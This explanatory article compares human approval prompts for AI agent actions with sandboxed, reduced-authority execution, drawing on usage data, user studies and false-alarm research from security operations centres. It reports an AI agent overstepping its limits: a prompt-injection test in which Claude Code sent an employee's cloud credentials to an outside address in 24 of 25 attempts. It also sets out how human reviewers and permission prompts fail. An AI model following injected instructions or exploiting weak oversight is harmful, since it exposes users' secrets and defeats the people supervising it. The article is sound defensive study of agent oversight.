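# Running uncertain AI agent actions with limited authority instead of sending them to human reviewers

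## What does it mean to restrict an agent's action instead of sending it for review?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages. Some of these actions are risky, and often neither the model nor the software around it can identify them in advance. The usual safeguard is to stop and ask a person. The alternative is reduced-authority execution, which runs the action immediately but with less authority than the agent would normally have. An agent's authority is everything it is technically able to read, change, send or spend. For example, a command might run on a copy of the data or without a network connection, and an email might stay in the drafts folder.

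### Tool calls and the review queue

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as a shell command to run or a message to send. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes its next call. A long task repeats this loop many times. Before a call runs, the software can drop it, hold it, or change the conditions under which it will run.

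An approval prompt pauses an agent's action and sends it to a human reviewer. This is called escalation, and the actions waiting for an answer form the review queue. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's permission to write a file, run a shell command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. With one developer and one agent, the queue rarely holds more than one action, and the main drawback is interruption, though interruptions add up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a request to refactor an authentication module, which can set off dozens of prompts.

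A reviewer's workload grows with the number of agents. Suppose *n* agents each attempt *a* actions an hour, a share *e* of those actions goes to one reviewer (the escalation rate), and each request takes *t* hours to examine. The reviewer then gets *n* × *a* × *e* × *t* hours of work every hour. Ten agents attempting 60 actions an hour each, with an escalation rate of 10% and one minute per request, take up all of the reviewer's time. If the workload rises further, the backlog grows until the agents slow down or the reviewer speeds up, and it's much easier for the reviewer to speed up.

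The load is rising because agents take on longer jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives METR's estimate for GPT-5 as about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Anthropic cites a METR estimate of nearly five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR's time estimates measure a task's difficulty, not how long an agent runs unattended, but harder jobs generally need more tool calls. Anthropic found that most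 unattended runs in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Reviewers under this kind of load fail in several known ways. In approval fatigue, they become less careful as permission requests pile up. In alert fatigue, they respond less to warnings because many are false, repeated or unhelpful. In automation bias, they tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. Rubber-stamping is approving requests without examining them, but a high approval rate alone does not prove it. Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count, and most of those requests may well have deserved approval.

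### Four responses to an uncertain action

Suppose a company's nightly billing job has started charging some customers twice, and an agent has to fix it. The agent needs to run the tests, edit the project files, install a software package, correct the wrong entries in the live production database, and email the affected customers. All five steps are reasonable, but each could go wrong. The tests might be connected to the live payment system. The package might contain hostile code. The database correction might change ten thousand rows when the agent expected it to change forty.

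For each step, the software can allow the action as it stands, refuse it, escalate it for review, or run it with reduced authority. Reduced authority often means running the action in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. These limits are enforced from outside the model.

| Action | Allow | Refuse | Escalate | Run with reduced authority |
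|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Tests run with all the agent's access, including any live payment keys | The repair goes ahead untested | A person reads the command, then the tests run with full access | Tests run at once in a sandbox with no network and no live keys |
| Edit project files | Edits can land anywhere the agent can write | The agent can only describe the fix | A person reads each edit before it lands | Edits land at once, but only in the project folder and on a separate branch |
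| Install a package | The installer runs with full access to the machine | The agent works with what is already there | A person checks the package's name and origin first | The package installs in a disposable environment that holds no credentials |
| Change the production database | The entries change immediately | The entries stay wrong until someone else corrects them | A person reads the query, then it runs on live data | The query runs on a copy, or the agent gets read-only access and writes a correction script |
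| Email customers | The messages go out | Customers hear nothing from the agent | A person reads the text and the recipient list, then the messages go out | The agent saves drafts, or sends only to a test inbox |

An approved action normally runs with full authority, so if the reviewer misses a problem, no further safeguard stops it. Reduced authority can instead leave the task unfinished, as the lower rows show. The agent gets more or less what it needed for the tests, the edits and the package, but the wrong charges stay in the database and the emails stay in drafts until somebody applies the script and presses send. Restriction postpones that decision until a person can look at one finished correction and a batch of messages instead of a string of separate requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how carefully the person looks at either point, how much harm the delay does, and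 how hard a mistake would be to reverse.

Few agent actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately, without seeing the longer sequence, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not of tasks with an irreversible step. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 500 calls would contain four.

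Existing products combine these responses. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in an international report on managing the risks of agents, describe OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. They also describe OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which starts with network access off and can edit files only in its workspace. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had approval of individual actions and 16 had configurable limits on scope, so at least ten had both.

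Some pauses have little to do with safety, and restricting the agent can't replace them. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons Claude Code stopped and turned to its user. The most common, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. In the billing case, a sandbox can limit the damage from a badly chosen refund policy, but someone still has to tell the agent whether the company wants to issue refunds or credits.

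### The likelihood of a failure and the damage it does

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. The second quantity is the blast radius: the most damage an action could do with the authority it has. Review works mainly on the first and restriction mainly on the second, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful and *B* its blast radius. With no safeguard, the expected harm is at most

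*p* × *B*.

A reviewer who stops a share *c* of harmful actions (the catch rate) lowers the bound on expected harm from *p* × *B* to *p* × (1 − *c*) × *B*. A restriction that shrinks the blast radius from *B* to *B′* lowers it to *p* × *B′*. With both in place, the bound is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *B′*.

Suppose the database correction has a 1% chance of being badly wrong and could do $100,000 of damage. The bound on expected harm is then $1,000. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad corrections lowers it to $200. Running the correction on a copy, where the worst outcome is $500 of wasted work, lowers it to $5, though the live entries remain wrong. The $500 limit holds only if the agent can't reach the live database from the test environment. If that environment contains a password for the live database, *B′* equals *B* and the restriction does not lower the bound.

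Review and restriction partly overlap. A reviewer can sometimes narrow an action as well as block it. Bengio and colleagues note that LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each call. Some restrictions also make a failure impossible rather than just smaller.

The two methods differ more sharply in what people need to know to use them. A reviewer has to judge whether the action is safe, which can be hard even when the command is short. Wang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete all the .tmp files in a project directory, which is harmless or ruinous depending on what the project keeps in them. If the deletion runs on a copy, nobody has to make that judgment yet, but whoever sets up the copy has to know what the agent can reach from inside it.

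A test that Anthropic ran on itself in February 2026 shows why this can matter. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine instructions but included a step to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. This was one prompt at one company, so the result is not a general rate. But with *p* that close to one, the remaining way to reduce the risk was to limit the damage, and an approval prompt would have gone to the same employee who had pasted in the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case, which means blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

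Anthropic also argues that better models and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage keeps growing because people give capable agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine there. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in the view that containment makes wide access acceptable. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that human participation is indispensable, and they count limits on scope as one form of it, since a person chooses the limits. They object that new sub-goals appear while an agent works, so no user can specify every permission beforehand, and that users who keep clicking "always allow" widen the boundary with nothing to narrow it again. That seems right, and it means that restricting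 an agent still requires human judgment, but about the boundary around many actions rather than each action.

### An old principle under several names

The practice has no settled name. Wang and colleagues call one version "sandbox auto-approval", in which commands run without an approval prompt because they run inside a sandbox, with some loss of flexibility. Anthropic uses the term "containment". Engineers also talk about narrowing an agent's permissions, or "attenuation". The term attenuation comes from systems in which a program holds an unforgeable ticket, called a capability, for each thing it may use, and can pass on a weaker ticket that permits, say, reading but not writing.

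All of these descend from the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in their 1975 survey of computer security, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires, so that an accident, error or attack does less damage. They paired this principle with fail-safe defaults, under which a program starts with no access and the designer must justify each permission. They called the approval step a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which is meant to create an opening for human judgment. In an example that combines least privilege with a prescript, an airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management.

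The airline can write down the reservation agent's permissions once because its duties stay the same from day to day, but the billing agent may need the database for ten minutes and never again. Bengio and colleagues therefore extend least privilege so that an agent's permissions fit its current task and change with it, and any increase needs explicit authorisation. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that permissions which change at a program's request while it runs add a great deal of complexity. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a certain file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access, can alter the access list, or can alter who may alter it. The same check applies to an agent that can write to the folder holding its own permission settings.

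## How carefully do people check what agents ask to do?

An approval prompt only helps if somebody reads it, notices the problem and refuses. People usually cite the approval rate as evidence of whether this happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a rate of 93% in early 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the rate had risen to 97% by August. Anthropic thinks the newer figure suggests that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but simple arithmetic shows that an approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people check.

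Suppose 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those five and approves the other 99.5%. Someone who never looks approves 100%. So half a percentage point separates the two, and even that gap is easy to lose, because people also refuse safe requests when a command is clumsy or they have changed their minds. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

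(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) + *p* × (1 − *c*).

If 0.5% of requests are dangerous (*p* = 0.5%), a 97% approval rate could come equally well from a reviewer who catches every dangerous request and refuses 2.5% of the safe ones or from one who catches none and refuses 3% of the safe ones.

The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of commands that still triggered a prompt may have changed. To measure the catch rate, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous, and the practical way to do that is to plant dangerous requests themselves.

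### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the vendor was recording. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with its auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in the user's place.

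The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and the other cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have stopped only 6 more commands, 943 instead of 937, so in this setting human review as a backup to auto mode would have added almost nothing.

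Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how large those groups were or how the vendor chose when to plant the command. If the timing wasn't random, the late group could contain more fast clickers, since they get through more prompts.

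The test setting is a bigger worry than sampling error, which is only about two percentage points either way on the 13.6%. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, and a command that would wipe a project is less alarming when nobody owns the project. Knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful than usual, or it might have reassured them that the vendor had made everything safe. It's also unclear how expert they were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of its announcement but developers in a chart caption, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

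Because each person was tested on only one command, the results also don't show whether everyone catches roughly one in seven such commands or a few careful people catch nearly all of them, which matters a good deal when deciding who should review. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it reported the results in an article announcing that the product would become the default. Willison, an independent developer, found it easy to believe that auto mode beats constant approvals, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions.

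### Catching errors and refusing everything

Anthropic does not report how many safe prompts the testers refused. That figure is needed because a reviewer who refused every request would score 100% on a test that counts only the errors people catch. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, explains that such a test rewards suspicion.

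The standard remedy comes from signal detection theory, which uses two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches (here, the catch rate). The false-alarm rate *FA* is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The reviewer's sensitivity is

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones. The criterion, −½ × [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*FA*)], measures how strongly the reviewer leans towards letting things through.

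If the testers refused 3% of safe prompts, which is roughly how often Claude Code users refuse prompts of any kind, their *d′* was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, meaning they could tell safe from dangerous a little and strongly tended to approve. Someone with the same sensitivity but no bias towards approving or refusing would catch about 65% of dangerous commands, but would also refuse about 35% of safe ones, which would make the agent close to useless. If the testers instead refused 13.6% of safe prompts, their *d′* was zero and they were in effect refusing at random. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore catch more dangerous commands but also refuse more safe ones. How many more depends on the testers' refusal rate for safe prompts, which Anthropic hasn't given.

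*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates from a smaller test that no employer sponsored. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions and refused only about 6% of the actions that the tasks required. Pooled across those 34 participants, these rates give a *d′* of about 1.8.

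The tests differ in many ways, so no single cause explains the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions and answered 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had already seen more than 50. Whether an action was unwanted was also a matter of personal preference. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, and a public post about the user's travels 21% of the time.

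The rarity of bad actions probably matters as well. Nearly two in five of Yan's actions deserved a refusal, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and that it has been hard to eliminate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses it as a shift in the criterion, which would mean that people who rarely see a target come to demand more evidence before they report one.

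Tests should therefore plant few errors, or the reviewers will look better in the test than they are at work. Anthropic's design follows this principle well, with one dangerous command per session. Real dangerous commands are presumably rarer still, so 13.6% could overstate how often people catch them in everyday use. It could also be an underestimate, because the testers had nothing to lose.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and in its earlier article it called auto mode arguably a step backwards for anyone who approves every action carefully. This is consistent with the test, because an engineer examining one database change is in a different position from a tester who has already answered fifty prompts.

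### What practitioners say about their own habits

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines how software practitioners decide on permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 people between June and August, half of them working in Sweden and most of them for large companies. They then built a survey from recurring themes in the interviews. It drew 115 usable responses, and 107 of those respondents went on to the permission questions. The researchers recruited through their contacts, social media and word of mouth, so people with strong views on agents may be over-represented. All the answers are self-reported.

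Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all much alike. Another complained about having to click something every ten seconds when the point of the agent was to go faster.

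Deadlines have a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver something described reading none of it, testing the result and shipping it if it worked. Agents can show their reasoning, which in principle helps a reviewer judge a request, but 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. More than half still wanted permanent logs of what the agent had done. A log is useful after something has gone wrong, even if nobody read it at the time.

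About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A clearly dangerous command in the middle of routine work should meet both conditions, yet Anthropic's testers approved 86% of such commands. The testers were different people in a different setting, so this doesn't show that respondents misreported their own behavior, but it suggests treating self-reported care with some caution.

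People also choose to be less careful when they think any damage would be limited. About 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they were less attentive there. This is sensible, provided the isolation works.

Developers who carefully review the code agents write don't necessarily check agents' actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September and kept 203 responses after screening 583 submissions. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of those careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete files or expose a password without leaving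 a trace in the code, so reading the code afterwards doesn't replace checking the command before approving it.

Developers who knew about the dangers didn't seem to check more carefully either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suspected that this was because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts.

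### Rules that stop the prompts

Many requests never reach a person because users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Claude Code lets users write allow-rules, which name commands that may run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created one for shell commands as of June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python script can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

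Data from the security company UpGuard (2026) provide a partial outside check on Anthropic's figures. In January, UpGuard analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories. Of these files, 14.5% allowed any Python script, 14.4% allowed any program run through Node.js, and 22.2% allowed the command that deletes files. Only 1.1% contained a rule denying anything. These shares are lower than Anthropic's, but each file covers one project, while Anthropic counted users, who may each have many projects. Developers who publish such files may also not be typical.

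UpGuard also reports that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which may cover the command with any arguments. The software treats repeated approval as a preference. Salerno and colleagues argue against this inference, because repeated approval may only mean that someone is tired or late.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Before the simulated day began, one group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules later sent them actions they hadn't requested, they approved 67%, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The comparison isn't fully fair because it leaves out actions that people's rules had already blocked or allowed. But some participants went against their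 earlier views. The group approved 24 of the 56 unrequested actions sent to them that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. They also felt just as much in control as everyone else.

Permission prompts are becoming less common in Claude Code. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, so the figures on manual approval increasingly cover people who chose to keep it or whose employers chose it for them.

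### Why plans get more scrutiny than commands

Before starting a task, Claude Code can present a plan and wait for the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people check some dialogues more carefully than others.

That is probably right, but rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a danger. Users reject a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them tell Claude what to change, so some of the 39% are requests for a revised plan. Users also often choose to enter planning mode, in which case they have already decided that the task needs discussion.

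Frequency may partly explain the gap, since a session may contain dozens of command prompts but only one or two plans, which gives people less chance to tire of plans. Fatigue within a session can't fully explain it, though, because testers who saw the planted command early still approved it about 83% of the time. They may already have formed a habit of approving commands in their ordinary work.

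Plans are also easier to read. Wang and colleagues found that plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports of file damage to prompts that showed a command without its effects. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets, though those developers may be more cautious in general.

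Poor legibility can't directly explain why testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between having information available and noticing it. Anthropic's testers had the information on the screen. Legibility might still matter indirectly, if people have stopped reading commands after years of seeing unreadable ones.

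Higher stakes don't explain the pattern well. A plan can commit the agent to hours of work, but a single command can delete a production database. Survey evidence on whether people check riskier actions more carefully is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 21% often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet and outside tools, so people seem to take some account of risk. But developers on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

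A better explanation may be how often reading turns up a problem. People find something to change in about two in five of the plans they read, but something to refuse in only about three in a hundred commands. Yan's participants spent roughly eight seconds on each action, and at that pace a hundred prompts take about 13 minutes to review and lead to about three refusals. The most common problems also show up in plans. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

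This account also fits the research on rare targets, but it is partly circular, since people refuse few commands in part because they don't read them. To separate the explanations, a researcher could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, and vary how many prompts came before it, but none of these studies did that.

### Interrupting instead of approving

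As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's February 2026 usage study that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users no longer check each action and instead intervene when the agent goes wrong.

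Some of the increase in interruptions may follow directly from automatic approval, since users who approve every step have little need to interrupt an agent that already keeps stopping. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. Even so, the figures suggest that automatic approval isn't just neglect. Similarly, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

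Interrupting an agent works for mistakes that take time to develop, such as a rewrite that spreads into the wrong part of a project. Anthropic points out that it depends on the user having the skill and attention to notice the mistake, and expects it to work less well as commands grow more complicated and people run several agents at once. It doesn't help with a single fast command, which can delete files or send a message before anyone can stop it.

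## What do false alarms do to security analysts?

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its analysts were reviewing machine-generated warnings long before coding agents existed, and researchers have measured the effects on them more than on people who review coding agents. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) note in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that these teams typically have two to ten members and mostly operate around the clock.

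Detection tools compare activity with a set of rules and raise an alert when a rule matches, for example when a machine contacts 250 others within five seconds. Other software collects the alerts, combines related ones and shows the result to an analyst. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual division of labour, in which first-tier analysts pick out the likely attacks, second-tier analysts investigate them and plan the response, and a third tier deals with threats to critical operations.

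A possible attacker can carry on while an alert goes unanswered, whereas an agent has to wait until someone answers its approval prompt.

### Why most alerts are false

When attacks are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts. Axelsson explained why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and the argument also applies to agents. Suppose agents take 1,000 actions, 2 of them harmful, and a detector flags 95% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.9 harmful actions and 49.9 safe ones, so under 4% of its roughly 52 alerts are real.

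In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful actions that the detector flags, and *f* the share of safe actions that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

(*p* × *h*) / [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

Nearly all actions are safe, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising *h* from 95% to 100% therefore increases the share of real alerts only from 3.7% to 3.9%, while halving *f* nearly doubles it, to 7.1%. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one safe action in 500.

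Axelsson's example was a small installation that produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alerts were to be real. Axelsson expected that if only a small share of alerts were real, the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them all, even if there were few enough to investigate. But no one had run experiments on this in intrusion detection at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

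The detector in the worked case is still useful, because it flags only 52 of 1,000 actions and catches nearly all the harmful ones. The ten agents from the earlier example attempt 600 actions an hour between them, so they would produce about 31 alerts an hour. At a minute each, a reviewer could check them all in about half an hour, but would find something wrong in only about one alert in 27.

### What the alerts at one centre were about

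In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, together with reports on 227 successful attacks. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because the alerts cover 2018 to 2022 and the attacks go back to 2002. Only 11 of the attacks fall within the period of the alerts.

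A better figure comes from the 14.4 million alerts raised between December 2020 and July 2022, of which 1,114, or about 0.01%, were connected with successful attacks. This figure still counts alerts rather than attacks. A single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, so it apparently accounts for almost all of the 1,114.

An automatic system handled 45% of the alerts in that period, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Reading them at a minute each would have taken more than 25 hours a day per person. Network monitoring also could not detect 4 of the 11 attacks. The centre has an unusually open network, so a company's figures might be quite different.

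Most of the other alerts were not mistakes by the detector. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were what analysts call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24%.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) drew attention to this distinction in *99% False Positives*, after interviewing 21 practitioners at seven centres. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the interviews suggested that most of those alarms were benign triggers. For instance, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java works as intended, but a company that depends on old versions gets many alerts it can do nothing about. A false alarm in the strict sense involves no security event. One analyst had a customer that sold some kind of "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data,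 so every sale set off an alarm about a database attack.

A better-written rule would fix the furniture problem. Benign triggers are harder to remove because the analyst needs to know what is normal in that organisation and what has recently changed. Another interviewee's team spent time on a burst of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Centres often respond by adding exceptions to their rules, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) documents how these accumulate.

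Approval prompts for agents have much the same problem. A warning that a command will delete files is usually correct, but the user usually wants the files deleted. Software that recognizes deletion commands more accurately will still show these prompts. To avoid them, it would have to know what the user had asked for or limit which files the command could reach.

### Judging one alert and searching through many

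Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether false alerts make people worse at recognising real attacks. They analysed results from 51 volunteers at an American university. Each volunteer reviewed 50 alerts and decided whether to pass each one to a senior analyst. The alerts concerned accounts that had logged in from two distant places, such as Seattle and Moscow, within a suspiciously short time. Volunteers were randomly assigned to one of two groups, with false alerts making up 50% of the total in one group and 86% (43 of 50) in the other.

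The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they passed on, with medians of 83% and 86%. Precision, the share of passed-on alerts that were real, was 80% in the first group and 33% in the second. Layman and Roden describe this 47-percentage-point difference as 47% lower. The second group also took about 40% longer, 18.8 minutes compared with 13.4.

Precision probably fell mostly because a larger share of the second group's alerts were false. A typical volunteer in the first group passed on 83% of the real alerts and, judging by the group's precision, about 21% of the false ones. At the same rates, that volunteer would have passed on roughly 6 real alerts and 9 false ones from the second group's set, a precision of 39%. So the second group may have judged individual alerts about as well as the first. Average accuracy over all the alerts was almost identical, at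 75% and 76%.

These volunteers spent about 21 seconds on each alert, compared with 16 in the first group. Fatigue doesn't explain the extra time well, since tired reviewers might be expected to speed up. Layman and Roden suggest that the volunteers may have seen too few real attacks to learn what one looked like.

None of this is strong evidence for or against fatigue. Everyone finished in under an hour, and the groups reported similar workloads and confidence. With only seven real alerts, one miss changed a volunteer's score by 14 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have failed to show a decline in detection. The second group did have a lower mean score, at 69% against 78%. The volunteers also had little reason to dismiss an alert. One described passing on extra alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", which had no downside for that volunteer. A developer has more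 reason to approve an agent's command, because refusing it means dealing with an agent that has stopped working.

False alerts did seem to hurt detection when people had to find the attack themselves. Rosso and colleagues put 124 students, in 63 groups, to work on a university's monitoring system and inserted two attacks into recorded traffic. Some groups used the default rules, while the others used a quieter configuration with 14% of the active rules switched off. The disabled rules covered matters the centre had no interest in, such as chat software, and neither attack triggered any of them.

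With the quieter rules, 71% of groups reported at least one of the two attacks, compared with 57% with the noisier rules, a difference that could be due to chance. But the odds of reporting the attack that raised only one high-priority alert were about three times higher with the quieter rules, and the odds of reporting both attacks were about eight times higher. There was no clear difference for the other attack, which raised several high-priority alerts.

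These ratios are very uncertain because they come from only 63 groups, and the students knew that at least one attack was coming. Rosso and colleagues also knew which rules were safe to switch off, which staff at a working centre can't be sure of. The pattern still makes sense, because Layman and Roden's volunteers had to answer every alert and so couldn't overlook a real one, while Rosso and colleagues' students had to decide which alerts to open. False alerts may therefore do more harm by hiding a real one than by impairing people's judgment of the alert in front of them, at least during the first hour.

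An approval prompt is more like the first task, since the agent waits for an answer, and a log that someone checks afterwards is more like the second. But having to answer isn't enough to make reviewers catch dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers saw their planted dangerous commands one at a time and still approved most of them.

### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

Moosmann and colleagues asked twelve analysts at a European centre to judge six cases from the centre's real alerts. The analysts had 30 minutes, used their normal tools and had to explain each decision. They were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but they also gave a correct explanation in only 22 of the 72.

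Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed everything would have scored 67%. This makes the analysts' 83% less impressive than it sounds. They were right in 19 of 24 decisions on the two real threats. The gap between correct verdicts and correct explanations was widest for some harmless activity by developers, which 11 analysts classified correctly but only one could explain.

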